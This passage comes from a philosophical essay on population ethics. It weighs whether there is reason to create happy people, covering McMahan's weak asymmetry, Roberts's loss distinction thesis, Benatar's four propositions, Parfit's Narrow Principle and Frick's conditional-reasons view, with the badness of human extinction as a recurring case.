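Chappell also has to explain why existing people seem to come first. Melinda Roberts gave the example of Ann, who exists, and Ben, who need never exist. Ann's quality of life is close to zero, and you can either improve it greatly for several decades or create Ben with a life as good as the improvement. Clearly you should help Ann. Roberts takes this to support a view on which Ben's missing happiness has no moral significance. Chappell answers that benefiting badly off people like Ann may matter more. If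 Ben never exists, he is not badly off, because he has no level of welfare. If the existing person is already very well off, Chappell finds it less clear that she should come first. People who still favour her may be partial to those who exist independently of the choice, but this would only make Ben's happiness count for less.

### A weaker asymmetry

Treating happiness and misery exactly alike, as in the bottom row of the table, has consequences that McMahan calls "quite literally unacceptable". The reason to create a happy person would be as strong as the reason not to create an equally miserable one. There would also usually be a stronger reason to create a happy person than to save an existing one, because saving someone's life preserves only the good years he has left, whereas creating a person usually produces a whole lifetime of good.

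McMahan and Chappell both accept what McMahan calls the Weak Asymmetry, that the reason not to create a miserable person is stronger than the reason to create an equally happy one. It follows from the common belief that harming someone is worse than failing to give them a benefit of the same size. McMahan rejects the objection that nobody goes without a benefit when a happy person is never created, because nobody escapes a harm when a miserable person is never created either. The objection would therefore also undermine the idea that people should avoid having miserable children because doing so would harm them. The common belief is only that the reason to benefit people is weaker, so it does not support the claim that there is no reason to create happy people.

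There is also a case for giving less weight to benefits that consist in someone's coming to exist. Suppose you can either extend a future person's life from 60 years to 80, or ensure that someone who will live to 80 is born instead of a different person who would live to 60. Both options add 20 good years. If you choose the second, the person whose life you could have extended can complain that he will die 20 years earlier than he might have, and that helping him would have left nobody worse off. If you choose the first, the different person who lives to 60 can only say that your choice was good for him, since he would otherwise never have existed. McMahan suggests that this is why benefits matter more when it would be worse for someone not to get them.

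In 2024, McMahan argued that harms differ from goods because it matters little whether a harm is worse for anyone. On his view, the reason not to create a person whose life would contain a harm is about as strong as the reason not to inflict an equal harm on someone who exists regardless of the choice.

Creating a person may also reduce the power of goods to cancel bads. Most people think it wrong to harm someone without his consent as a means of giving him an equal benefit, so it may take more than an equal amount of good to make up for a harm. Suppose each unit of good cancels only half a unit of bad. Then the life with 60 good and 40 bad still has 10 units counting against it, although it is worth living, while the life with 40 good and 60 bad has 40 units against it. The reason not to create five people with lives worth living would be 50 units strong, stronger than the reason not to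 create one miserable person. The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius calls this kind of result a "Sadistic Conclusion". McMahan preferred in 2013 to discount only the reason-giving function of goods, which avoids the problem. In 2024 he admitted that his view may imply the conclusion, though he thinks there may be a way out.

The problem of numbers is harder to avoid. However little weight we give to creating a happy life, creating enough of them will outweigh saving an existing person. If creating someone counted for a thousandth as much as saving someone, creating 1,001 people would count for more than saving one. In 2009 McMahan found results like this "very difficult to believe", and he concluded that the asymmetry might be the only view that fits our strongest intuitions. He now thinks the weaker asymmetry is the most plausible view, despite its problems.

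### Human extinction

The number of missed lives matters most when the missed good is the whole human future. *Debating myself on whether "extra lives lived" are as good as "deaths prevented"*, a post on the blog Cold Takes, compares the 8 billion people alive today with an estimate that 625 quadrillion people could ever be born, or about 78 million for each person alive. Even if each missed life counted for only a millionth as much as a death, the missed lives would outweigh the deaths of everyone alive today by 78 to 1.

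McMahan uses extinction as evidence for the impersonal view. In his lecture *Human Extinction and the Morality of Procreation* (2025), he noted that many people think extinction would be catastrophically bad, and some think it would be the worst thing that could realistically happen. Extinction would be bad partly because it would frustrate the interests of the people alive at the time, and perhaps those of people in the past. But he argued that if it is as bad as many believe, that must be mainly because a vast number of good lives would never be lived. In that case there must be a moral reason to create people just because their lives would be worth living.

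Some examples of human extinction remove most of its harms other than the loss of future lives. Derek Parfit, a British philosopher whose work shaped population ethics, imagined that people discover a way to live for a thousand years that makes them infertile. Everyone chooses it, and human history ends when they die. Glover similarly imagined a pill that makes everyone alive as well off as possible but also infertile. If taking the pill makes things worse, it must be because of the people who will never exist.

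The argument won't persuade people who don't share that judgement. The Center for Reducing Suffering, a research group, warns against inferring the value of happy lives from the badness of extinction, because people who imagine extinction tend to imagine violence, frustrated preferences and violations of consent too. It suggests imagining instead that people voluntarily stop having children. Other philosophers explain the badness of extinction without counting the lives that would be missed. Beard and Kaczmarek (2020) report in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction* that Elizabeth Finneron-Burns appeals to harms to existing people, such as premature death, and that Frick appeals to what extinction would mean for humanity as a whole. Finneron-Burns's explanation gives no reason to object to a pill that only made existing people's lives better.

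Another objection is to measuring the loss from extinction as a sum of happiness. Owen Clifton notes, in a paper summarised by Queen's University in Ontario, that a big enough dystopia might contain more happiness overall than a utopia. Yet it seems to matter terribly if extinction prevents the utopia, but not if it prevents the dystopia. This counts against adding up happiness, but not against every impersonal view. Awesome Lives, for example, allows loving relationships and worthwhile achievements to count too, and concerns only lives of very high quality.

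Roberts (2025), in *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition?*, thinks McMahan's explanation has a gap. She agrees with him that possible people matter for their own sakes, that they matter even in outcomes where they never exist, and that coming into existence with a happy life is a benefit. But it does not follow that extinction is worse than survival because, she argues, a person can matter without all of her losses mattering. McMahan also has to show that a loss someone incurs by never existing counts against an outcome as an ordinary loss does.

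Roberts denies this. On her loss distinction thesis, a person's loss counts against an outcome only if that person exists at some time in that outcome. The loss someone suffers when hit by a car therefore counts against the outcome in which it happens. Losing happiness by never being born does not count, because the person never exists in the outcome where she loses it. Roberts thinks that, all else being equal, extinction makes things neither better nor worse.

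Roberts uses the thesis to answer what she calls McMahan's parity argument. McMahan reasons that we should not create a miserable child because doing so is bad for the child. Creating a happy child is good for the child in the same way, he argues, so there should be a reason to do that too. Roberts replies that both children matter, but that the miserable child incurs a loss in the outcome where she exists, so the loss counts against creating her. The happy child incurs a loss only in the outcome where he does not exist, so the loss does not count against leaving him uncreated.

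Chappell had already criticised an earlier version of this thesis, which Roberts called variabilism. He thought it might seem ad hoc and couldn't explain why anyone should leave the apple alone. Roberts responds to the first objection with an example about kittens. She doubts that failing to create a kitten makes the world worse in roughly the way that abandoning a kitten in her hands would. She also doubts that creating 20 happy kittens could make up for abandoning that one. The example supports giving existing animals priority, but the weaker asymmetry does too, so the example doesn't show that uncreated animals count for nothing. Roberts doesn't need to prove her thesis to make her point against McMahan, though, because if it is credible, he can't simply assume that it is false.

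In McMahan's other argument, we could settle a distant planet with a vast number of people. It is statistically certain that most would have lives well worth living but a small proportion would be miserable. Say that for every 1,000 lives with 60 units of good and 40 of bad, there is one with 40 units of good and 60 of bad. On the asymmetry, goods cancel bads only within the same life, so the 1,000 good lives count for nothing while the miserable life counts for 20 units against settling. We would have to leave the planet empty, however many happy people could live there. McMahan thinks we ought to settle it. On the impersonal view, the balance is 19,980 units in favour of doing so.

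Roberts agrees that settling the planet is permissible, but not because one person's happiness can make up for another's misery. Before the decision, each possible settler has an excellent chance of a good life and a small chance of a miserable one. She compares this with parents whose existing child will have a life worth nothing unless they take a gamble. The parents may take it because it will very probably improve the child's life greatly, even though it could leave the child miserable.

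The comparison is imperfect, because the parents don't know that the gamble will turn out badly for anyone, whereas whoever sends the settlers knows that it will turn out badly for some of them. Roberts also holds that the settled planet, with its miserable minority, is a worse outcome than the empty one. So on her view, it is permissible to settle the planet knowing that this makes the world worse. This is coherent, but it weakens the link between what is permissible and what has good results, and some people will find the impersonal explanation simpler. Still, her explanation keeps the asymmetry from implying that we must leave the planet empty. To refute her, McMahan would have to show that settling it is required, and fewer people are sure of that.

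Roberts quotes the dilemma that ends McMahan's paper on extinction. If the reason to create a well-off person is weak, the reason to avoid extinction will be weaker than many people think. If it is strong, it explains why extinction matters but implies that people have a duty to have children much more often than most would accept. Chappell's explanation makes the second option less alarming, because even a strong reason need not become a duty when acting on it demands so much. But it would also permit every couple in a generation to decline to have children, so humanity could die out without anyone having done wrong, even though the result was a catastrophe.

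### Are people containers for value?

A common objection to the impersonal view is that it treats people as mere containers for value. If what matters is how much good the world contains, it seems not to matter whose good it is, and a person could be replaced by someone equally happy without loss. McMahan noted in 2009 that if happiness and misery are fully symmetrical, not creating a happy person may even be worse, in impersonal terms, than killing an existing one, since a whole life usually contains more good than the remainder of one.

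One reply is that a happy life is good for the person who lives it. People who refuse to create a child who would live in agony are concerned about what the life would be like for the child, and nobody accuses them of treating her as a container for pain. People who create a happy person can have the same kind of concern. But McMahan (2009) thought that benefiting a person can't be anyone's reason for creating them, because there is nobody to benefit when the choice is made. At most, one could aim to create more good, which would then be good for someone. This is close to treating people as containers for good, which was the objection.

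He has since come closer to the reply. In *Compensation for Wrongful Life?*, a draft prompted by a 2021 British court case, he discusses the principle that people who are going to have a child have reason to have a better-off one. He suggests that it can be understood as resting on the benefits to whoever comes to exist. Roberts reports that he now thinks possible people matter for their own sakes, and not merely because their happiness adds to a total. She agrees, so they do not disagree about whether people are containers.

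This answers the charge about motive better than the charge about replacement. Someone who cares about possible people for their own sakes may still think that enough of them can outweigh an existing person. McMahan can say that killing is a harm, and that the reason not to harm people is stronger than the reason to create happy ones. Dying is also worse for the victim, whereas never creating a happy person is worse for no one. These points give an existing person much more weight, but not unlimited weight. Roberts asks whether a parent could make up for mistreating one child by having 20 more, and she thinks that no number would be enough. Someone with an impersonal view can agree only by adding a rule that forbids the mistreatment whatever good might come of it.

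### Is an empty planet a tragedy?

Benatar raises another doubt about the impersonal view when he remarks that we need shed no tears for absent happy people. He argues that if the absence of pleasure were bad when nobody exists, we would have to regret that a happy person never came into existence, and regret it for that person's sake. But there is nobody for whose sake we could regret it.

McMahan replies that when a miserable person is never created, there is also nobody for whose sake we could be relieved. Yet almost everyone, including Benatar, thinks it is better if she never exists. So the lack of anyone to pity can't by itself show that an empty planet is no worse than a planet of happy people.

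The impersonal view also doesn't imply that anyone should weep over an empty planet, because a loss can be real without being worth mourning. But if a colony would appear on the planet unless you ate an apple, Chappell thinks it would be indecent to eat it, because you could so easily prevent the loss.

However, the size of the loss remains a problem. If every happy life adds the same amount of value, the emptiness of billions of planets is a greater loss than all the early deaths in human history, and it is odd that almost no one sees it as a misfortune. Discounting the value of new lives reduces the loss, but only a very heavy discount would make it one that people ordinarily regard as minor.

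Chappell mentions another possibility, which he credits to Thomas Hurka, that creating more people is better the fewer people there already are. On this view, the first flourishing population matters enormously and later ones matter progressively less. Human extinction could then be a catastrophe, while leaving one more planet empty would be only a small loss. The drawback is that the value of a new life depends on how many other people there are, even distant people the new person will never have anything to do with.

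## The view that a missed good is bad only if someone exists to miss it

On the deprivation view, a missed good is bad only if someone exists at some time who would otherwise have had it, so there is no loss on an empty planet to discount. The woman who dies at 30 is such a person, and so is the friend who never gets his book, but the couple's unconceived child is not. Broome (2005) thinks most people care about others in roughly this way. They want the lives of the people there are to go better, but have "no natural interest in having more people about".

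This view explains why nobody has to create happy people, but not yet why nobody should create miserable ones, since a person who never exists doesn't benefit from avoiding misery. Defending the procreation asymmetry also requires a reason why misery counts against creating a person but happiness doesn't count in favour of it.

### What it takes to break a duty

Narveson explained the difference by a claim about duties, that whenever people have one, it must be possible to say on whose account they have it. Eating a chocolate bar normally affects nobody else, so whether to eat one is a matter of taste. He thought the same of having a happy child, apart from the effects on other people. The utilitarian J. J. C. Smart had written that he could not help preferring a universe of two million happy beings to one of a million equally happy ones. Narveson answered that this was a matter of taste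 too. He argued that although people ought to keep their promises, it doesn't follow that they ought to make as many promises as possible.

Narveson also explained in logical terms why the Smiths, whose child has a painful disease, break a duty and a childless couple does not. Under the duty to relieve suffering, if any person is suffering, one should reduce that suffering. People comply with this duty if they help a sufferer or if there is no sufferer to help, but they can break it only if somebody suffers.

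However, the same reasoning may imply that having any child is wrong. Narveson noticed that a duty to make everyone as happy as possible would rule out having most children, since few will be as happy as possible, and he concluded there is no such duty. But every child also suffers to some extent, and her parents could have prevented all that suffering by not having her. Narveson clearly had miserable lives in mind when he wrote that people should not have children "if we know that they would suffer", but nothing in the logic of duties limits the rule to those lives.

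### Parfit's proposal

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) compared two cases. In the Wretched Child, a woman knows that any child she has would be so diseased that he would live for only a few years, in pain that nobody could wholly relieve. In the Happy Child, a couple could have a happy child without making things worse for themselves or anyone else. Many people think that it would be wrong to have the Wretched Child, but that the couple have no moral reason to have the Happy Child.

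Narveson claimed that causing someone to exist can't benefit them. Parfit argued that if it can't be bad for them either, the objection to having the Wretched Child must come mainly from a principle against increasing the total amount of suffering. He found it hard to accept that principle while entirely rejecting the matching principle about happiness. Claiming that suffering matters more than happiness doesn't help, because entirely rejecting the happiness principle requires that happiness not matter at all.

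Parfit thought there was a better explanation. On this explanation, this part of morality concerns only what is good or bad for people, and causing someone to exist can be good or bad for them, even if it is not better or worse for them than never existing. Parfit added what he called the Narrow Principle, on which it is wrong, other things being equal, to do what would be bad for, or worse for, the people who ever live. If the woman has the Wretched Child, his existence is bad for him, but if the couple do not have the Happy Child, their decision is not bad for anyone who ever lives.

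People ordinarily infer that if something is good for someone, its absence is worse for them. Under the principle, this inference holds for the friend and his book but fails for the Happy Child. The principle counts a failure to benefit someone as bad as long as that person exists, so it doesn't rest on the familiar idea that harming people is worse than failing to benefit them.

James Sterba objected that the Narrow Principle only restates the asymmetry. Parfit (1987), in *A Reply to Sterba*, answered that several general theories of morality could support the principle. On T. M. Scanlon's theory, for instance, morality rests on people's wish to justify their actions in terms that nobody else could reasonably reject. One might conclude that an act is wrong only if someone has an unanswerable complaint about it. The Wretched Child would have such a complaint, but a child who never exists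 has none.

Parfit thought we must give up the view that an act can't be wrong if it is bad for no one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* states a version of the intuition behind that view, that an act can be wrong only if it makes things worse for some existing or future person. Parfit imagined a 14-year-old girl who has a child and gives him a bad start in life, though his life is still worth living. If she had waited several years, she would have had a different child with a better start. Her actual child can't complain, because he would otherwise never have existed. Similarly, if people today use up the world's resources, those who live after the resulting decline would not have been born under another policy. Parfit believed there is a moral objection to both choices. This is a problem for the deprivation view too, since the better start is a good that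 nobody who exists has missed.

He also thought that the Narrow Principle could produce contradictions. Suppose that either Jack or Jill will exist, and that whoever does will have a life much worse than nothing. If Jack exists, this is bad for him and good for nobody, so the outcome with Jack is worse than the outcome with Jill. By the same reasoning, the outcome with Jill is worse than the outcome with Jack. The contradiction disappears if each outcome is credited with the good of the other person's avoiding such a life. The two outcomes are then equal, but only because avoiding such a life counts as good even when the person who avoids it never exists.

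### Benatar's four propositions

Benatar builds that idea into his account of value. He asserts four propositions, using pain and pleasure as examples of harms and benefits in general:

1. Pain is bad.
2. Pleasure is good.
3. Absent pain is good, even if there is nobody to enjoy its absence.
4. Absent pleasure is not bad, unless somebody is deprived of it.

The last of Benatar's propositions is the deprivation view, and the third covers miserable people who never exist. Benatar infers from the propositions that coming into existence is always a harm, though someone could accept them and reject the inference. Ben Bradley has argued that the propositions are inconsistent, because the presence of pleasure can't be good unless its absence is worse.

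Benatar supports the propositions by arguing that they best explain four other judgments that most people accept, each of which treats misery and happiness differently.

| Subject | Misery | Happiness |
|---|---|---|
| Procreative duties | We have a duty not to create people who would be miserable. | We have no duty to create people who would be happy. |
| Prospective beneficence | It makes sense not to have a child because she would suffer. | It is strange to have a child because doing so would benefit her. |
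| Retrospective beneficence | Parents can regret, for a suffering child's sake, that they created her. | Nobody can regret, for a happy child's sake, that they did not create her. |
| Distant places | We are rightly sad about people who suffer far away. | We need not be sad that happy people are absent from empty planets. |

The propositions explain each part of the table in the same way. Suffering is bad and its absence is good, so there is a duty to prevent it, a reason not to have a child who would suffer, and something to regret if the child is born. A happy life would be good for the person living it, but its absence is not bad if she never exists, so nobody has to bring it about or regret its absence. Benatar suspects that most people also accept the asymmetry in his propositions until they see that it leads to antinatalism, and then look for a way to avoid that conclusion. He insists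 that any replacement explain all four judgments, and he counts it in his favour that one asymmetry can do so.

### Other ways to explain the judgments

Spurrett (2011), in *Hooray for babies*, thinks Benatar has given too little support for his asymmetry. In Benatar's account of their dispute, Spurrett denies that people generally accept the judgment about procreative duties. Many religious people believe God commands them to have children, and some nationalists believe they owe children to the nation. Benatar replies that neither duty is for the sake of the children. Spurrett also points out that people sometimes say they want a child for the child's own sake. Benatar dismisses this as loose talk, like addressing the dead in a death notice. He has a point about God and the nation, since those duties have nothing to do with the value of a happy life to the person living it. His dismissal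 of what would-be parents say is less convincing, because ordinary judgments are supposed to be his evidence.

Elizabeth Harman accepts that there is something to explain but argues for a simpler asymmetry, in which our reasons not to cause suffering are strong and our reasons to give people good experiences are much weaker. Draper (2023), in *Benatar and Beyond*, finds this unsatisfying. In a choice like the one between helping Ann and creating Ben, most people think there is much more reason to help the person who exists. Both options provide benefits, so the difference between harms and benefits can't explain this judgement, whereas the deprivation view can. McMahan's suggestion that benefits matter more when it would be worse for someone not to get them would fill this gap, but it is an addition to Harman's explanation.

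Thaddeus Metz proposes that people may start any life that would be worth continuing, and no others. Benatar objects that this merely restates the judgment about procreative duties. To explain the judgments about beneficence, Metz suggests that when nobody exists, absent pain is "not bad" and absent pleasure is "not good". Benatar replies that these two evaluations are symmetrical, so they cannot explain why people treat pain and pleasure differently. He adds that Metz does not explain the judgment about distant places.

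Rivka Weinberg, who is sympathetic to Benatar's conclusion but not to this argument for it, relies on the fact that nobody has interests unless they exist at some time and on the principle that we have obligations only to people who do or will exist. On this view, there may be a duty not to create unhappy people, because they would exist and be unhappy, but there is no duty to create happy people, because failing to create them would set back nobody's interests.

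Benatar argues that Weinberg applies the principle selectively. He considers a supposed duty not to create a person called Sad and a supposed duty to create one called Happy, and asks what happens when people break or fulfil each.

| Supposed duty | If people break it | If people fulfil it |
|---|---|---|
| Not to create Sad | Sad exists, and this is against her interests. | Nobody exists whose interests have gained. |
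| To create Happy | Nobody exists whose interests have suffered. | Happy exists, and her interests have gained. |

Weinberg's explanation uses only the middle column. If we looked only at the right-hand column, there would be a person in favour of the duty to create Happy and nobody in favour of the duty not to create Sad, which would reverse the asymmetry. Weinberg's fact and principle apply equally to both columns, so something else must justify choosing one over the other.

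The charge also applies to Narveson's view and to the Narrow Principle, both of which depend on what happens when people do the wrong thing. Narveson could answer that duties work this way, because nobody breaks a duty to a person who doesn't exist. But this shows only how people would break a duty they had, not which duties they have. If there were a duty to add happy people to the world, a couple could break it without failing anyone.

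Under David Boonin's Actual Persons Principle, there is a moral objection to choosing an option that makes things worse for someone who actually exists as a result. Boonin also holds that absent pleasure is worse than present pleasure even when nobody exists to miss it, provided the person's life would have been worth starting. So the happy child's absence is a loss in one sense, but nobody does wrong by allowing it. Benatar replies that this accounts only for the judgment about duties, because if the absence of happy people is worse, empty planets are something to regret whether or not anybody did wrong.

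Benatar then imagines an alternative principle on which there is a moral objection to failing to choose an option that makes things better for someone who actually exists as a result. It concerns actual people just as much as Boonin's does, but it gives the opposite results. Some people might prefer Boonin's version because failing to avoid misery leaves a victim and failing to create happiness doesn't. Benatar thinks this begs the question, since it again considers only what happens when people fail to do what they should.

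### Pains and pleasures, or whole lives?

Benatar's explanation may not account for the judgments either. Yoshizawa (2021), in *A Dilemma for Benatar's Asymmetry Argument*, observes that the four judgments are about whole lives, miserable or happy, while Benatar applies his propositions to the individual pains and pleasures within lives. The difference matters because nearly every happy life contains some pain.

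Consider again a life with 60 units of good and 40 of bad. If we apply the propositions to each pain and pleasure separately, the 40 units of bad count against creating the life, since their absence would be good, but the 60 units of good don't count in its favour, since their absence would not be bad. So there is a reason not to create this happy person, which supports antinatalism but doesn't fit the common judgment that people have no duty either to create such a person or not to. The propositions also conflict with the other judgments, since they imply that parents could cite the prospect of an ordinary happy life as a reason not to have a child, and that we could be glad that distant planets have no happy people on them.

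Suppose instead that we add up the goods and bads first, then apply the propositions to the life as a whole. The life with 60 good and 40 bad is happy, so its presence would be good and its absence is not bad. Nobody has a duty to create it or to avoid creating it. A life with 40 good and 60 bad is miserable, so its presence would be bad and its absence is good. All four judgments now follow, but antinatalism does not. Yoshizawa concludes that Benatar can explain the four judgments or reach antinatalism, but not both.

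Benatar suggested, as a possible answer, that the four judgments reflect ordinary, imprecise thinking, while antinatalism comes from applying the propositions precisely. Yoshizawa replies that such a gap in an explanation is excusable only if there is no other good explanation, and that the one based on whole lives is at least as good as Benatar's. Tim Bayne had already argued that the best explanation lies in the difference between good and bad lives. Benatar responded that this restates the judgment about duties, but Yoshizawa thinks Bayne was using a claim about value to explain a claim about duty. *David Benatar's Argument from Asymmetry* defends Benatar's argument with qualifications, but also criticises the attempt to support it as the best explanation of other judgments.

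Yoshizawa's argument leaves the deprivation view intact but separates it from antinatalism. Anyone who wants the view to support the asymmetry has to apply it to whole lives. McMahan's puzzle then returns, because the goods in a life must be able to make up for its bads without giving anyone a reason to create that life.

### Variabilism

Roberts's loss distinction thesis is also a form of the deprivation view. A person incurs a loss in one possible outcome if she would have had more well-being in another, but the thesis doesn't count the losses of people who never exist. Its earlier version, Variabilism, which Chappell quotes and criticises, doesn't count them either.

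Suppose that never existing has a value of zero. A miserable child whose life is worth −20 then loses 20 units by existing, and on Variabilism this loss counts. A happy child whose life would be worth 20 loses just as much by never existing, but his loss doesn't count, because he doesn't exist. Both children still matter on Variabilism, whereas on actualism only people who actually exist matter.

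On this view, it is also permissible to have happy children. Roberts describes a third child she could have had but didn't, who would have been as well off as possible and whose existence would have left nobody else worse off. An antinatalist would still say that having her would have been bad. On Variabilism, the child would have lost nothing by existing, so having her would not have been bad. On the same view, it also wasn't bad that Roberts didn't have her.

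Variabilism does well in some cases with three options. Suppose you can create nobody, create Ann with a well-being of 1 and Ben with 9, or create only Ann with 10. The last two options produce the same total well-being, but many would think it wrong to create both people because that is so much worse for Ann. Variabilism implies the same, because Ann's loss of 9 units counts if you create both, whereas Ben's loss of 9 units doesn't count if you create only Ann, since he never exists. Chappell thinks regret can explain this without Variabilism. If you create both, Ann's existence gives you a reason to regret your choice, but if you create only Ann, nobody exists who gives you such a reason.

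Chappell objects that Variabilism is ad hoc and can't explain why anyone should leave the apple alone. Chappell also compares the actual world with one in which Bob had always existed instead of Ann, with an equally good life. On Variabilism, neither world is better, because each person's only loss is in the world where he or she never exists, and so doesn't count. Chappell thinks that people who put existing people first would regret Ann's absence more than this allows, especially if she were their own child. This objection is weaker than the others, because a parent can be attached to her daughter without thinking that a world with someone else's daughter instead is morally worse.

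The example causes more trouble for Variabilism if Bob would have had a much better life than Ann. Each person's only loss is still in the world where he or she never exists, so Variabilism again gives no reason to prefer either world. Parfit's 14-year-old girl faces a similar choice between having a child now whose life goes less well and having a different child later whose life goes better. By itself, Variabilism gives her no reason to wait.

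### Why does only happiness need someone to miss it?

Chappell asks why Roberts counts the losses of people who come to exist but not their benefits. We could reverse Variabilism and count a gain only if the person exists in the outcome where she gains. The happy child's 20 units would then be a reason to create him, but the miserable child's escape would not be a reason against creating her, because she wouldn't exist to gain from it. Almost everyone would reject this. But if that is the only reason to prefer Roberts's version, then Variabilism depends on the asymmetry and gives it no independent support.

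Benatar must also explain why the absence of pain is good when nobody exists to enjoy it, if the absence of pleasure is bad only when somebody exists to miss it. In a reply that Yoshizawa quotes, Benatar says that we can judge absent pain by the interests of the person who would exist in one of the two outcomes. The miserable child's interests favour the outcome in which she never exists, but by the same test the happy child's interests favour the outcome in which he exists. If a possible person's interests can make the absence of pain good, they should also be able to make the absence of pleasure bad.

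Spurrett argues that plausible duties to prevent pain require possible sufferers, and do not straightforwardly extend to preventing the sufferers from existing. A doctor who relieves a patient's pain leaves her better off, but when a couple don't conceive a child who would have been miserable, no child is better off. If Spurrett is right, the absence of pain may also be good only if someone exists to be spared it.

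Someone could concede this and still object to creating the miserable child because the pain would be bad for her if she existed. But that objection is open to McMahan's parity argument, since a happy child's pleasure would also be good for him if he existed. Dropping Benatar's claim about absent pain therefore doesn't remove the difficulty.

Draper tries to explain Benatar's propositions with a more basic claim, that pain is bad unconditionally but pleasure is good only if its subject exists at some time. If Jane never exists, the pleasure she would have had has no value, so its absence is not bad, but it is still good to avoid the pain she would have had. Benatar's propositions follow from this claim, but Draper admits that the claim is itself "extremely puzzling" and compares the explanation to pushing a bump in a rug further along.

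Chappell offers what may be a real explanation, though only of a weaker asymmetry. Suppose you must either prevent the birth of Moe, who would be miserable, or prevent a smaller harm to someone who already exists. If you give Moe's interests less weight because he does not exist, and so let him be born, you can predict that you will have reason to regret giving them less weight once he exists. If you give less weight to a happy person's interest in existing, and so do not create him, you will not have the same regret, because he never exists. So if people should avoid choices they can predict they will regret, they may give less weight to possible people's interests in existing but not to their interests in not existing.

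This has some support apart from the asymmetry. Most people would think it wrong to benefit one child at a greater cost to a second child whom they know they will have. However, the argument shows only that people may give less weight to missed happiness, and Chappell doesn't think it has no weight. Benatar's question to Weinberg also applies here, because people can predict that they will be glad if they have a happy child, and the argument doesn't explain why regret should matter and gladness should not.

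The idea that an act is wrong only if someone can complain about it gives a clearer answer. A complaint needs somebody to make it, so leaving a person uncreated produces no complaint, whether their life would have been happy or miserable. Creating a miserable person does produce a complaint, while creating a happy one does not. On this account, the absence of pain does not have to be good for anybody, as long as it leaves nobody with a complaint. Belshaw (2024), in *Anti-Natalism and the Asymmetry*, argues that the position most people favour, on which starting a good life is permitted but not required, is untenable. But that position is what one would expect if morality consists entirely of complaints.

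The problem with this view is that it allows no moral objections without a victim. The 14-year-old girl's child has no complaint, and neither do the people who live after the world's resources run out, or the colonists who never appear because someone ate an apple. Anyone who thinks that any of these choices is wrong must accept that some moral objections don't depend on a victim. The lack of a victim would then be no reason to dismiss an objection based on missed happiness.

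## The view that reasons to benefit people depend on their existing

Defenders of the deprivation view have trouble explaining why the absence of pleasure is bad only if someone is deprived of it, when the absence of pain is good even if no one exists to benefit. Frick's conditional-reasons view avoids the problem because it starts from reasons instead of value, so it needs no premise about whether an absent good is bad. Most critics discuss the article version (Frick 2020), but Frick's dissertation already contains the main argument.

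### What a defence has to answer

Frick thinks that any defence of the asymmetry must answer two objections without assuming what is in dispute. One, which he calls the objection from benefit, is that we have moral reasons to do what is good for existing people, for instance by saving their lives. A happy life would be good for a new person too, so there should be a reason to create her. This objection relies only on McMahan's point that a life can be good for someone without being better for her than an alternative, so it doesn't assume that existing is better for her than never existing.

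The objection from symmetry is in effect McMahan's parity argument that if the prospect of a miserable life is a reason not to create a child, the prospect of a happy life should be a reason to create one.

Like Draper, Frick denies that a general difference between harms and benefits can answer these objections. Our reasons not to create miserable people seem as strong as our reasons not to make existing people miserable, but our reasons to benefit people seem weaker when the question is whether to create them. The general difference can't explain this contrast.

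Other theories have tried to answer by limiting whose well-being counts. On a view David Heyd has put forward, only people who already exist count, so a child's future agony is no reason not to create her. Parfit's Narrow Principle counts everyone who ever lives, which led to the contradiction about Jack and Jill. In Frick's version of that case, one person would live in agony for 25 years and the other for 50, so if you must create one of them, you should obviously create the first. But once you have, only that person's suffering counts, and the principle implies that you should have created the other. Frick concludes that such theories should focus on how well-being matters instead of whose well-being matters.

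### Well-being as something to promote

According to what Frick calls the teleological picture, the only proper response to something good is to promote it, that is, to make as much of it as possible exist. G. E. Moore, an early twentieth-century Cambridge philosopher, thought that the right action is the one that brings the most good into the world. On this picture, a reason to make existing people happier is also a reason to create more happy people, because both increase happiness. Frick calls this inference the Transfer Thesis.

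Frick thinks the picture misunderstands how people are related to their well-being. He believes that well-being matters because people matter, and not the other way round. You can promote wisdom, or the existence of bears, but you can't promote one particular person or bear. So if promotion is the only response to value, people seem to be mere containers for well-being, as critics of the impersonal view complain. That view also leaves out love, respect and other attitudes we have towards particular people.

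The Transfer Thesis also seems false of other values. People ought to treat one another justly, but Frick thinks it would be absurd to have a child so that there would be one more person to act justly. If justice worked like that, no society could be perfectly just, because adding members could always make it more just. We also have strong reasons to make people free and equal, but these aren't reasons to create more free and equal people.

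### The promise analogy

Frick's closest comparison is with promises. Suppose you are thinking of promising a neighbour that you will walk her dog tomorrow. If you promise, she has a claim on you, and so you have a reason to walk the dog. She has no such claim if you don't promise, so the fact that you would keep the promise is no reason to make it. But if you know that you will be away tomorrow, you have a reason not to make it.

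Frick calls reasons of this kind bearer-dependent, because they depend on the existence of someone who bears the claim. He argues that our reasons to benefit people are bearer-dependent too. The statement that Sam is not happy could be true because Sam exists and is unhappy, or because there is no Sam. On Frick's view, Sam's happiness matters only because Sam matters, and Sam matters because of properties that give him moral status, such as having a good of his own and being able to choose his ends. Someone who never exists has no properties, so if there is no Sam, it does not matter morally that Sam is not happy.

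Frick then argues that if there had been a moral reason to create Sam, ignoring it would be a matter of moral concern. Leaving Sam uncreated is not a matter of moral concern, so there was no such reason. This is Frick's answer to the objection from benefit. We have reasons to benefit people who will exist whatever we do, but those aren't reasons to create anyone.

### Standards that apply only sometimes

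If our reasons to give people well-being depend on their existing, it is still unclear what could count against creating a miserable child, who doesn't exist yet. Frick answers that a standard can apply to some outcomes and not to others. We have a reason to avoid an outcome that fails a standard applying to it, but no reason to make a standard apply just so that we can meet it.

He gives the example of a climber on Mount Everest, who needs a working oxygen mask. If she doesn't have one, she has a reason not to climb, but owning an excellent mask doesn't give her a reason to climb. If she stays at home, she doesn't need one. Similarly, creating a person introduces a standard to be met, that person's well-being.

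| Decision | No standard applies | The standard is met | The standard is failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promising | You make no promise | You promise and walk the dog | You promise and don't walk the dog |
| Climbing Everest | You stay at home | You climb with a working mask | You climb without one |
| Having a child | You have no child | Your child's life is worth living | Your child's life is not worth living |

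In each row, there is a reason to avoid the last outcome, but the standard gives no reason to prefer an outcome where it is met to one where it doesn't apply.

Frick admits that this idea is already asymmetrical, so simply asserting that well-being is a standard of this kind would assume what he set out to defend. His theory therefore depends mainly on the argument about people like Sam, which is meant to show that missed happiness gives us no reason to create anyone. He uses standards to bring both halves of the asymmetry under one explanation.

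### Turning a conditional into a reason

Frick also expresses the theory in a more exact form. Compare two things that a couple might accept:

- If we create a person, we have a reason to make her life worth living.
- We have a reason to ensure that, if we create a person, her life is worth living.

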